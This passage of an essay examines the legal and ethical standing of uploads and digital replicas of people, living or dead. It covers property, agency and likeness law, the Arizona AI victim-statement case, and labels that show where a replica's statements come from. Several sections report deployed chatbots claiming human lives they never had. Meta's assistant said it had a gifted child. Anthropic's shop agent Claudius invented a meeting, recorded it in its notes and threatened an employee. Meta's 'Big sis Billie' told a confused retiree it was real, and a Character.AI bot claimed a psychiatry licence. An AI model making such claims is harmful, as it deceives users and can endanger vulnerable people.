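Suppose a clinic scans Marta and starts an upload of her while she is still alive. The upload seems to remember choosing her house and signing the papers. The house is still Marta's, because she has not sold it or given it away. If remembering a purchase were enough to make someone the owner, anyone who could copy a homeowner could create a rival owner.

Suppose Marta has died, her husband has inherited the house, and someone starts an upload from a scan of her brain. If the upload asked for the house back, it would be a little like a person who comes home after a court has mistakenly declared them dead. Many legal systems have rules for such cases, which often let the person recover at least part of what the heirs still hold. But those rules help only someone who did not die, so a judge would first have to accept a theory of identity on which Marta survived.

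Two uploads from the same scan make the problem harder. Both wake on the same morning, and each claims to be the sole owner of Marta's house. They can't both be right, and evidence from Marta's life can't settle which one is, because both remember the same things, such as where she hid the spare key.

A judge could prefer the upload that the company started first, but a lead of a few seconds on a server is a poor reason to give someone a house. The judge could also order a sale and divide the money equally among the uploads. That rule would reward copying. If one of the two uploads started $k$ more copies of itself, its group would receive

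$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

of the money, so eight extra copies would bring the group's share from a half to nine-tenths. Inheritance lawyers know a similar problem from families of unequal size, and one solution is to divide an estate by branch rather than by head. Each of the first two uploads would then keep half, and the one with eight copies would have to share its half nine ways.

A legislature could pass such a rule, and it might work well, but it would be a rule of inheritance. Each upload would receive half the value of Marta's house as one of her successors, without having shown that it is Marta.

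Debts, citizenship and criminal sentences are harder to divide than a house. A court might make both uploads responsible for a single debt, since the bank lent the money once and should not collect it twice. Both could perhaps hold Marta's citizenship, but if both could vote, people could win elections by copying voters. If Marta had committed a crime, punishing both uploads in full would double the punishment for one act, but splitting a ten-year sentence into five years for each would hardly be equivalent to the original sentence.

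### Acting for someone who has died

Someone can have legal authority to act for Marta without being Marta. While she was alive, she could have signed a power of attorney letting her sister sell the car or deal with the bank in her name. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, such authority ordinarily ends when the person who gave it dies. A durable or lasting power of attorney continues if that person becomes unable to make decisions, but it also ends at death. An executor or administrator then takes charge of the estate.

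Even during Marta's life, her replica would probably not have been her legal agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, classes computer programs as tools of the people who use them. When a shop's software sells a coat automatically, the shop has made the contract. If Marta's husband has the replica write to her bank as "Marta", he has sent the message himself and may have committed fraud.

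Marta could still ask in her will that her executor consult the replica before deciding how to divide her jewellery. But the replica could not change the will. If it said "I've decided that my sister should have the ring", the sister would gain no right to the ring, because the law normally requires the person making a will to sign it in front of witnesses.

### Who controls a likeness

Laws on digital replicas mostly treat them as things that people make and use, much as older laws treated photographs in advertisements. These laws let people control imitations of themselves, and after death that control passes to their heirs or other rights holders.

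| Law or proposal | Protection after death | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's Civil Code, as amended in 2024 | 70 years | People whose identity had commercial value |
| New York's Civil Rights Law, 2021 and later amendments | 40 years | Performers, and others whose identity had commercial value |
| NO FAKES bill in the US Congress, reintroduced in 2025 | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | Everyone |
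| Danish government's proposal of 2025 | 50 years | Everyone |

None of these courts or statutes gives the replica itself any rights. In California, for example, someone who puts a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film without the necessary consent owes at least $10,000 to whoever holds the celebrity's rights, and the replica is not a party to the dispute.

The two state laws would do little for Marta, because her identity had no commercial value. The federal bill and the Danish proposal would also protect private people, but their rules on replicas concern how a person looks or sounds, and Marta's replica produces only text. Her heirs might do better with copyright. The writer of a message ordinarily owns its copyright, which passes to her heirs with the rest of her property. It is disputed whether a company infringes that copyright by training a model on the messages.

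Giving heirs control of a likeness also fits poorly with public opinion, since respondents in the survey about Catherine gave her own wishes far more weight than her parents' permission. A law that lets heirs license a likeness may permit a replica the dead person would have hated, unless she left instructions against it or left the right to someone who would refuse.

### Laws for and against personhood

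Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and "environmental elements". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient", stopping them from owning property or running companies, and preventing anyone from marrying one. Under such a law, Marta's husband could not marry her replica.

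A legislature can decide whether an AI system may own a house, because the law creates ownership, but it can't decide whether the system is sentient. If someone built a conscious upload, a statute calling it nonsentient would be false, though courts might still have to enforce it. It is also unclear whether these laws would cover uploads. An upload would run on a computer, but its lawyer could argue that it was a human being in a new form rather than an artificial intelligence.

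By contrast, the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argues in *Virtually Human* (2014) that a conscious "mindclone", built from a person's digital records, should share that person's legal identity. Personhood would then continue as long as the mind did, even after the body died, so Marta's death alone would not end her ownership of the house.

An advantage of this proposal is that Marta could gain nothing by copying herself. If she and her mindclone were one legal person while she lived, they would share one vote and one set of debts. But a court would need some way to tell whether a replica continued her mind, and the ability to talk like her would be a weak test. The proposal would also give whoever maintained the software a lot of power. A company that could edit Marta's opinions could influence what she did with her money.

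A replica might also control property without owning it. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that people can use US company law to set up a company with no human members and a founding agreement that ties its actions to a program's output. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. If it worked, the company would own Marta's house and make its decisions partly through the replica.

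### Predicting what a patient would want

Medical ethicists have proposed a use for replicas that requires no claim to be the original. When a patient can't say what they want and left no instructions, a relative usually tries to choose as the patient would have, but often guesses wrong. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies that put the same hypothetical cases to patients and to the people who would decide for them. The deciders predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time.

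In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own writing and, where available, past medical choices, to predict what the patient would prefer. They call this a personalised patient preference predictor. An earlier proposal relied on surveys of what similar patients wanted.

Suppose Marta has had a severe stroke and her husband has to decide about a feeding tube. The predictor predicts that she would probably refuse it, and shows him what she wrote about her mother's last months. This could help him even if the system has no memories and is otherwise nothing like her. Its prediction only has to be better than his own guess, or improve it.

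The weak results for individuals in the survey experiments are some reason for caution, particularly since the people who most need a predictor may be those with unusual views. Researchers could test a predictor by asking healthy people about treatments and comparing their answers with its predictions, but this wouldn't account for how people change their minds once they are ill.

As with the promise about the house, a prediction that Marta would refuse is not a refusal. Her husband's choice isn't her decision either, but the law assigns the choice to him or another relative and holds that person responsible for it. That person can consult a predictor and still make the choice.

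How the system presents its prediction could therefore matter a great deal. If it says "There is a 60% chance that she would refuse", Marta's husband can weigh the evidence and perhaps disagree. He would find it much harder to argue with "Please let me go" in Marta's voice, even though it carries the same information.

### Christopher Pelkey's likeness in court

US federal courts ordinarily require trial witnesses to have personal knowledge of the events and to swear or affirm that they will tell the truth. The personal knowledge requirement resembles Shoemaker's previous awareness condition. A replica built from Marta's messages would not meet the requirement, because the replica was not at the wedding. Lawyers could instead try to introduce the messages themselves as evidence. The rules are looser at sentencing, which is when a replica addressed an Arizona judge.

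In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, during a confrontation at a traffic light. A first jury convicted Horcasitas, but a court set aside the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected his claim of self-defence and found him guilty of manslaughter.

Before a US judge passes sentence, victims can describe what the crime did to them, and in a homicide case the family usually does this. According to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025), Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write her own statement and then wrote one for an AI likeness of her brother to speak. KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026) reports that her husband made the video and that she wanted it "to humanize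 Chris" for people who had never met him. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* describes the video as probably the first of its kind in a US court.

Wales told the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, about the video only the night before the hearing. Gattuso hesitated because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court, but she changed her mind when she saw it. Martinson (2025) reports in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that nearly 50 people sent written statements and ten spoke at the hearing on 1 May 2025, with the video coming last.

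In the version quoted in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), the figure on the screen began by disclosing that it was "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI", made using his picture and a profile of his voice. The video also included real footage of Pelkey. Later the figure called the video "a true representation" of who he had been, unlike his portrayal in the courtroom. It told Horcasitas that they could have been friends in another life, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

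The judge, Todd Lang, said from the bench, "I loved that AI." He called it genuine and said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He told the family that although they had asked for the maximum sentence, he had not heard Pelkey ask for it.

Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years. Early reports disagree about the sentence prosecutors had requested. Simple Justice's *Using AI, Judge Considers Dead Victim Impact (Update)* (2025), for instance, puts it at 9.5 years. The appeals court's opinion gives 9 years for the prosecution and 7 for the defence, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Lang acknowledged that he was exceeding the state's request. He imposed the presumptive, or standard, term for the offence, which was also the longest he could impose because the state had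 not alleged any aggravating factors.

The docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) dates the notice of appeal to the day of the sentencing.

### Why the appeals court ordered a new sentence

On 30 September 2026, three judges of that court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. They noted that no earlier Arizona case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim at sentencing. Horcasitas's lawyers had not objected to the video at the hearing, so he had to meet the stricter test of fundamental error. He argued that the recreation seemed authoritative and authentic and carried "undue emotional weight".

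The judges compared the video with photographs in an earlier case, *State v. Rose*, about the murder of a police officer in 2007. The photographs showed the officer's children at his grave, and according to *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), the court in that case thought the photographs came close to being unfair. But the children really had stood at the grave, whereas the judges wrote that the AI video "does not reflect actual events" and that it depicted thoughts that came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

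They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video. Playing back a recording differs from generating text in the same way, because only a recording is evidence of what the person said.

The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. It also argued that the script was consistent with a statement Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read out at the hearing. This is the best of the state's arguments because it rests on Pelkey's own words, but the judge already had those words without the video. The video added Pelkey's face and voice, and a message to his killer that Pelkey could not have written. Someone can believe in forgiveness without having decided to forgive a particular person for a particular act.

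The judges accepted that the family could tell the court what they believed Pelkey would have said, but objected that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between that belief and Pelkey's own opinions. The figure on the screen had called the video a true representation of Pelkey, and the judges wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error."

The opening disclosure accurately explained how the makers had produced the pictures and the voice, but a judge could understand all of that and still take the views for Pelkey's. In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026), a technology lawyer identifies the fault as misattribution, because the video presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. A disclaimer can be more useful when it corrects a false belief about permission. New York's 2021 law, as first passed,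 let film producers avoid liability for a dead performer's replica by stating prominently that nobody had authorised it. Permission was not the problem in Pelkey's case, because his family had given it.

The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos at sentencing hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Lang's own remarks give this some support. Newsday quotes him telling the family, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it," and the phrase "as you saw it" suggests he knew the video was the family's work.

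Yet Lang also spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness", although the line about forgiveness states a belief and does not say "I forgive you". He knew the family had made the video but still treated it as evidence of Pelkey's feelings. The mourners in Manning and colleagues' study likewise knew they were talking to software, and some still called the third-person version "grandma". Their conversations were private, however, while Lang was deciding how long a man would spend in prison.

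The ruling is weaker on how the video harmed Horcasitas. The judges conceded that the record did not show precisely how it affected the sentence, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". A plea for forgiveness would normally help a defendant. This one may have pushed the sentence up by making Pelkey seem kinder and his death a greater loss, but Lang had also heard from ten speakers and read dozens of letters, and the family had openly asked for the maximum. *Simple Justice*, a blog on criminal law, doubted at the time that the video had much influence on the sentence. Wales says that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though Bot Mutiny notes that he refers to it several times in the passage in the opinion.

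The judges held that relying on the video had made the procedure fundamentally unfair, so they did not need to show that Lang would have chosen a shorter term without it. That holding is easier to defend than a claim about the number of years, because Lang praised the unreliable part of the video while explaining the sentence.

### The case for allowing such videos

Paul Cassell, a law professor who campaigns for victims' rights, defended the video a week after the hearing in *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* (2025). He calls it a useful innovation that courts should generally allow, within reasonable limits set by the trial judge.

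Cassell starts from the purpose of victim impact statements, which is to inform the judge about the person who died, whom the judge never met. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed them even in death penalty cases, and Justice O'Connor wrote that they could offer "a quick glimpse of the life" that the killer had ended. Relatives already stand in for the victim in a homicide case, and Cassell sees an AI video as another way for them to do so.

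Cassell also compares it with older technology. A Utah statute lets prosecutors show the jury a photograph of a homicide victim taken while the victim was alive, and California's Supreme Court accepted an eight-minute home video of a victim and his family at Disneyland. Cassell adds that an emotional video at sentencing can't lead to a wrongful conviction, because guilt has already been decided. He accepts that some videos go too far.

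These comparisons show that courts tolerate a good deal of emotion, but not that they should accept invented speech, because the photograph and the Disneyland video both record real events. A closer comparison would be an actor dressed as Pelkey and delivering his sister's script. Few judges would mistake the opinions in the script for Pelkey's, but they might wonder why his sister had not read it herself.

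Cassell's argument about relatives is harder to answer. If Wales may tell the judge that her brother would have forgiven his killer, the video adds no new factual claim. It may also give the judge a better idea of what Pelkey was like, since a face and a voice convey things that a description can't. Wales made a similar point when she asked Gault why a family should have to convey 37 years of life in a two-hour hearing without using every means available. She compared her video to photography, which US courts took years to accept.

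When a sister gives her opinion, a judge can consider how well she knew her brother, whether grief has coloured her view, and what she wants from the sentence. Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge, which is a normal aim for a victim's relative. But when a likeness of the victim gives the same opinion, the judge may forget to consider those things. Cassell is right that the ban has a drawback, and allowing a silent or clearly narrated likeness might reduce it. The likeness would still have to avoid suggesting that Pelkey had said anything new.

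The ruling concerns only what a judge may rely on when choosing a sentence. Because the opinion was published, Arizona trial judges have to take account of it, but it doesn't bind courts in other states. It does not ban griefbots, stop the family from watching the video at home, or decide who owns a dead man's likeness.

Reports from early October 2026 gave no date for the new hearing and mentioned no further appeal. If the ruling stands, Judge Lang will pass sentence again. "Chris's sentiment does not change," Wales told Gault. "The delivery method will." She intends to give her own statement and, if necessary, to read aloud the script about forgiveness that she wrote for her brother's replica.

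## Deployed chatbots that claimed a life they never had

Some chatbots have described human lives that nobody lived, whereas Stacey Wales invented words for a man who had existed. These chatbots don't copy any particular person, so their claims to a past are easier to judge than a replica's. Their stories can't even be quasi-memories, because nobody experienced the events.

In April 2024 a parent in a private Facebook group for New York City families asked about "2e" ("twice exceptional") children, who are academically gifted and also have a disability. The parent wanted to hear from anyone with experience of the city's gifted programmes. According to 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*, the top-ranked comment came from Meta AI, Meta's assistant built into Facebook. "I have a child who is also 2e," it wrote. It praised the teachers at one named school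 and said it had heard "mixed reviews" of another district's programmes.

Group members challenged the comment. An Associated Press story in Newsday quotes the chatbot's reply: "I'm just a large language model, I don't have experiences or children." The comments then disappeared. Meta said the technology was new and might not always respond as the company intended. In the quoted apology, the chatbot retracted its claim to have a child but not its praise for the school, which a parent choosing a school could have counted as one family's experience.

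That week Meta AI also joined a forum near Boston where people swap unwanted things. Exactly an hour after someone posted a request for certain items, it offered a "gently used" camera and a nearly new air conditioner that it said it had never got round to using, though neither item existed.

### Why "I" comes with a past

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, in which "I" nearly always means a human being with a family, a home and a past. Online forums strengthen this pattern because when someone asks, "Does anyone here have experience with this?", people who have none rarely reply to say so. The replies therefore tend to begin by mentioning a child, a job or an illness like the one in the question. A model that simply predicts a typical reply to a parent's question will claim to have a child too.

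Facebook's settings may have added to the problem. According to its help page, the assistant would join a group conversation if someone invited it or if a question went unanswered for an hour. Under the second rule, the assistant responded to questions that no member had yet answered from experience.

Developers try to counteract the pattern by training assistants to describe themselves as AI. Meta's assistant could evidently do this, since it did so when challenged. But the parent had asked about schools, and an answer to that question is likely to include the phrase "my child." The phrase "large language model" became more likely once the assistant was challenged about what it was. The change in the text it was continuing could alone explain the difference between the two comments.

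Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommend thinking of such behaviour as role play (*Role play with large language models*, 2023). On their account, the model continues a conversation in whatever part the text so far suggests, and that part can change. This is a good reason not to call the comment about the child a lie, since a lie requires an intention to deceive, but a parent who believed the comment would still have been misled.

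Researchers had noticed the problem in training data before ChatGPT existed. For *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022), David Gros, Yu Li and Zhou Yu took about 900 short exchanges from nine sources and asked people whether a machine could truthfully give each reply. A machine could not truthfully say "That movie made me cry", for example. In some sources that developers commonly used to train chatbots, people judged 20–30% of the replies impossible for a machine. Their answers were similar whether they imagined a digital assistant or a futuristic humanoid robot. The study examined training data rather than chatbots' output, and the large models that followed had much more training of other kinds.

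### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Telling a model that it is software doesn't always prevent such claims. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reproduces part of the model's instructions, which describe it as "the owner of a vending machine" and give it a name, an email address and a home office, but also include the line "You are a digital agent". The staff nicknamed it Claudius.

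On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have gone in person to sign its contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

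Claudius's notes also described a meeting that never took place, in which the security team explained that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had modified Claudius to believe it was a real person. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius stopped claiming to be human.

These notes mattered more than a stray remark in a chat because Claudius used them in place of a memory. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Anthropic had given it a tool for saving information to check later. The invented meeting was now in those records, much as the widower's mistake about the thunder could enter Marta's archive.

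Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered from it. The setup was partly misleading, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic also warns against predicting a future full of such identity crises from one example. The customers were Anthropic employees, who knew they were dealing with a language model, so the claim to be human baffled them but doesn't seem to have fooled anyone.

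### "I'm REAL"

A similar claim had much worse consequences for Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. Horwitz (2025) tells his story for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Wongbandue had had a stroke some years earlier and had recently become confused at times. In March 2025 he exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. It flirted with him and suggested that they meet. He repeatedly asked it whether it was real.

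One chatbot told a user, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code. He planned to visit. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, without knowing whom he was going to see. He set off that evening, fell near a car park on his way to the train, and died three days later.

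Meta had put a notice at the top of the conversation that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. The profile picture had a blue tick next to it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. When the family opened the conversation on his phone the next day, his daughter saw at once that Billie was an AI. He had missed this on the same screen while he was confused and the chatbot was assuring him that it was real.

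His daughter thinks he probably wouldn't have made the trip if the chatbot hadn't called itself real. The fall was an accident, and nobody can be sure what else might have stopped him. But the transcript supports her, because he asked for the address only after the chatbot had answered his question about whether it was real.

Training data doesn't fully explain this case, because Meta chose to give the chatbot a sister's name, a woman's picture and a personal way of talking. The company's internal rules for chatbot behaviour, which Reuters obtained, ran to more than 200 pages and did not forbid chatbots from telling users they were real people or from proposing to meet in person. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected an emphasis on keeping people engaged.

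Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or to explain why it let chatbots call themselves real. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children but kept those that allowed false information or romantic role play with adults. Four months after the death, Billie was still flirting with users, and it invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

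An invented human biography doesn't have to mislead anyone. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes Theodore Trovato, a customised version of Claude presented as a 38-year-old woodworking enthusiast with a strong jaw and brown eyes. These details are as fictional as Billie's apartment, but Theodore's partner, a 44-year-old woman whom Tait calls Vera, knows that he is software and won't travel to meet him. Billie's claim was dangerous because Wongbandue sincerely wanted to know whether there was a woman in New York, and the chatbot answered as if there were.

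The line is harder to draw when a chatbot's fictional role includes a claim that people would normally check. In May 2026 Pennsylvania announced a lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reports that a state investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and found many characters. One of them, Emilie, was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient," according to Michigan Public (2026).

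Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro administration sues Character AI over fake medical claim* alleges that Emilie, a chatbot on Character.AI, said it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. According to Legal Reader, it also claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London. The state wants a court to stop what it calls the unauthorised practice of medicine. In 2025, when another lawsuit was in the news, a Character.AI spokesperson told Reuters that the company prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people. A user who had read that notice could still have been unsure about Emilie, because a patient would use a detail like a licence number to check whether a doctor was real.

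### How often chatbots do this

News reports can't show how common such claims are. Suppose an assistant sends 100 million replies a day. It would claim a childhood 100 times a day if one reply in a million did so, and a million times a day if one in a hundred did. A newspaper needs only one screenshot for a story, so the same headline could appear in either case. Reporters are also more likely to hear about an absurd claim, such as a chatbot saying it has a gifted child, than about a plausible one that nobody questioned.

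Researchers can better estimate how often chatbots make such claims by giving many models the same conversations. Lujain Ibrahim, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues did this in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025). They had another AI system play the user and counted 14 kinds of humanlike behaviour, including claims to a body or a personal history. The leading models they tested behaved much alike. Expressions of warmth, such as empathy and validation, stood out, as did the use of "I". Most of the 14 behaviours first appeared only after several turns, so a single-question test would miss much of what users see in longer conversations. Claudius, for example, had been running for weeks before it mentioned a blazer.

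The role a chatbot is assigned seems to strongly affect whether it admits to being an AI. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025), Alex Diep told 16 openly available models to act as professionals and then questioned them about where their expertise came from. When first asked, models playing a financial adviser said they were AIs about a third of the time, while models playing a neurosurgeon did so less than 4% of the time. The models also differed widely, and larger ones weren't reliably more honest.

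These results are about a year old, and newer systems may do better or worse. They also come from test conversations chosen by researchers. Measuring how often chatbots falsely claim to be human in daily use would require a sample of real conversations, which the companies hold.

### Real names on invented lives

Meta launched Billie in 2023 as one of 28 AI characters, using the likeness of the model and television personality Kendall Jenner, and deleted all 28 within a year. The version that Wongbandue talked to kept the old opening line but had a picture of a different woman, and Meta told Reuters that it "does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". Other chatbots keep a real person's name but change the facts of that person's life.

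*死后用AI克隆体代替自己陪家人 外国记者实测后把全家吓毛了* (凤凰网, August 2026) described a journalist, William, who tested a replica of himself from the Los Angeles company StoryFile. He gave the service photographs, a short recording and answers to dozens of questions about his childhood, loves and regrets. The replica looked and sounded like him, but it invented details of his life. It also turned his remark that he called his cat with a whistle into an occupation, "part-time cat whistler". His family found the replica cold and unsettling, and he deleted it.

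The article is a second-hand summary on a platform for user-uploaded material and doesn't describe any of the invented events, so it adds little to Renze's figures on how often chatbots get a person's life wrong. The cat whistle is more informative because the replica exaggerated something true. A fact-checker who compared the replica's statements with William's answers would find a source for it. A replica of Marta could similarly turn her one message about rain into a lifelong obsession with the weather.

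StoryFile contrasts its recorded interviews, in which real people answer real questions, with generative avatars that "can fabricate synthetic personas". If the account of William's test is accurate, the company now offers a product with that fault.

Other people have used simulations of the dead to comment on events after their deaths. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (2025) gives two examples. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in a school shooting in Florida in 2018, made an AI version of him that talked to journalists and members of Congress about gun reform. In India in 2024, a deepfake video showed the daughter of the Tamil Tigers' founder urging Tamils to fight for freedom, more than ten years after her death. Oliver's parents knew their son and may well be right about what he would have wanted, but they could only infer his views on a political campaign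 that his own death had prompted. Anyone who believed the Tamil video was real would have made the more basic mistake of thinking the woman was alive.

Someone made a Character.AI chatbot of Jennifer Crecente using little more than her full name and yearbook picture. Her ex-boyfriend had killed her in Texas in 2006, when she was 18 and in her last year of high school. Her father, Drew Crecente, found the chatbot in October 2024 through an automatic alert about a new mention of her online. According to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), the profile called her a "video game journalist" who was always up to date on entertainment news.

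She had never been a journalist, but her uncle, Brian Crecente, had founded a well-known website about video games. Her father suspected that a program had written the biography and made a mistake. If so, it probably made the mistake because her surname appears online mostly in connection with games. Nobody has confirmed this, and the user who made the chatbot remains unidentified.

Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that the profile's counter showed at least 69 chats. Drew Crecente asked the company to delete the chatbot, keep its data on whoever had made it, and prevent anyone from making another. He got an automated reply with a case number. His brother, who had almost 31,000 followers on X, complained there, and about an hour and a half later the company replied to the post that it had removed the chatbot for breaking its rules on impersonation.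 Drew Crecente pointed out that most families have no relative with such an audience.

He did not try talking to the chatbot, and he told The Washington Post that the factual errors were beside the point. An accurate biography would have appalled him as well. The errors still matter because they may have led users to believe that Jennifer Crecente grew up and had a career.

Vincent Conitzer, who works on AI ethics at Oxford, told Loh that the chatbot was "not quite impersonation", because it seemed clear that it was an AI model. Its profile did call it a "friendly AI character". From this, users could tell that an AI was writing the replies, but not that the girl in the photograph had died at 18 or that the journalist's career was made up.

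## How a system can label borrowed biography

The label on Jennifer Crecente's chatbot showed users only that an AI was speaking. A provenance label shows the user where a statement about a life comes from. When Marta's husband reads "I remember the storm on our wedding day", a complete label would let him answer five questions.

| Question | Answer for this sentence |
|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | A language model that a company runs |
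| Whose life is it? | Marta's |
| Where does the statement come from? | The rain comes from her anniversary message, and the storm has no source |
| How strong is the evidence? | Good for the rain, none for the storm |
| Who wrote or approved the words? | Software wrote them, and nobody checked them |

A label that covers only some of these questions can leave people misled about the rest, which is why the Arizona judges thought no disclaimer could fix the problem with the video of Christopher Pelkey.

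### The same reply with and without labels

The following scheme is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on mourners. Suppose Marta's archive also contains a message telling her niece that weddings should be small. Her husband asks about the wedding, and the replica replies:

> I remember the storm on our wedding day. All that rain! I'd still choose a small wedding.

Nothing here separates Marta's own words from the software's. The real phrase about rain even makes the storm more believable. Many companies would add a general notice:

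> *This is an AI simulation of Marta. It can make mistakes.*
>
> I remember the storm on our wedding day, and all that rain! I'd still choose a small wedding.

The notice is true, but Marta's husband commissioned the replica and knew this already. It also casts as much doubt on the words Marta wrote as on the ones she didn't. A third version keeps the notice, adds that nobody has checked the reply, and labels each statement:

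| Words in the reply | Label |
|---|---|
| I remember the storm on our wedding day. | Invented. Marta's messages mention rain but no storm. |
| All that rain! | Recorded. Marta wrote this to you on your ninth anniversary. |
| I'd still choose a small wedding. | Inferred from a message to her niece. Marta did not write this. |

Now he can trust the rain, ignore the storm, and decide for himself whether Marta would have said the last sentence.

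Software that can label the storm as invented could also leave it out. An "invented" label makes more sense when the user has asked for invention, for example by requesting a story about a holiday the couple never took. Spitale and Germani would not allow even that, because they argue that an ethical replica of a dead person should not simulate new memories and that its job is "to preserve, not to reinvent".

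### What each kind of label costs

A notice at the start takes the user a few seconds to read, but it can scroll out of sight, as Meta's notice did in Thongbue Wongbandue's conversation with Big sis Billie. Even if it stays on the screen, it can't show the user which sentences to doubt.

Repeating the notice solves the scrolling problem but interrupts the conversation, which may be painful for a man telling his late wife's replica about his day. People also stop noticing messages they see often. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call this "banner blindness". A reminder would help more when the user seems confused, or when the replica is about to describe an event, than at fixed intervals.

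The third-person mode builds part of the label into the grammar. "Marta wrote about the rain" shows whose life it is without extra text on the screen. This mode loses some of the warmth that many of the mourners in Manning and colleagues' study valued. A system can also invent events in the third person.

A link to the source message lets the user check a statement and see its context, which might show that "All that rain!" was a joke. But following links takes effort, and an old message may upset him when he only wanted to chat. The message to the niece also raises a privacy problem, because Marta did not write it to him. The company could name the message as the source without showing its text, but then he would have to trust the label.

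Links can also point to messages that don't support the sentence. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that about a quarter of the citations from four AI search engines did not support the sentence they were attached to. Current systems probably do better, but readers may not notice when a citation is wrong. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers, although people who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

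Separate marks for recorded, inferred and invented content give the user the most information and take up the most space. A company could use colours instead of words, but the user would have to learn what they mean. Colours also don't work on a phone call, where a second voice could read the labels aloud.

Missing marks are a more serious problem. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines but not others. People rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they did when no headline had a warning, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. If Marta's replica marked only the inventions it caught, the ones it missed would seem more credible. In the study, also marking true headlines as verified removed the effect, which is a reason to label every statement about the past.

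In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. In a replica, though, the same wording can mislead. If Marta's replica says "I'm not sure, but I think the umbrella was blue", her husband will hear Marta trying to remember, even though the system has no evidence about an umbrella. The system should therefore express its doubt outside her voice, in a note such as "Marta's messages don't mention an umbrella."

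### Whether software can label its own sentences

The easiest method is to ask the language model to label its own reply, but this is risky. The model would generate the label "recorded" the same way it generates the rest of the reply, so the label could be false too. A safer design uses a separate program that splits the reply into claims, compares each one with the archive, and marks a claim as recorded only if an archived message supports it.

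Even a good checker could mislead people if most of the claims it saw were false. Suppose only one in six of a replica's scenes is accurate, as in Renze's test with excerpts from her records. Of 600 scenes, 100 would then be accurate and 500 would not. A checker that judged nine scenes out of ten correctly would approve 90 of the accurate scenes and 50 of the others. The share of "recorded" labels that were wrong would be

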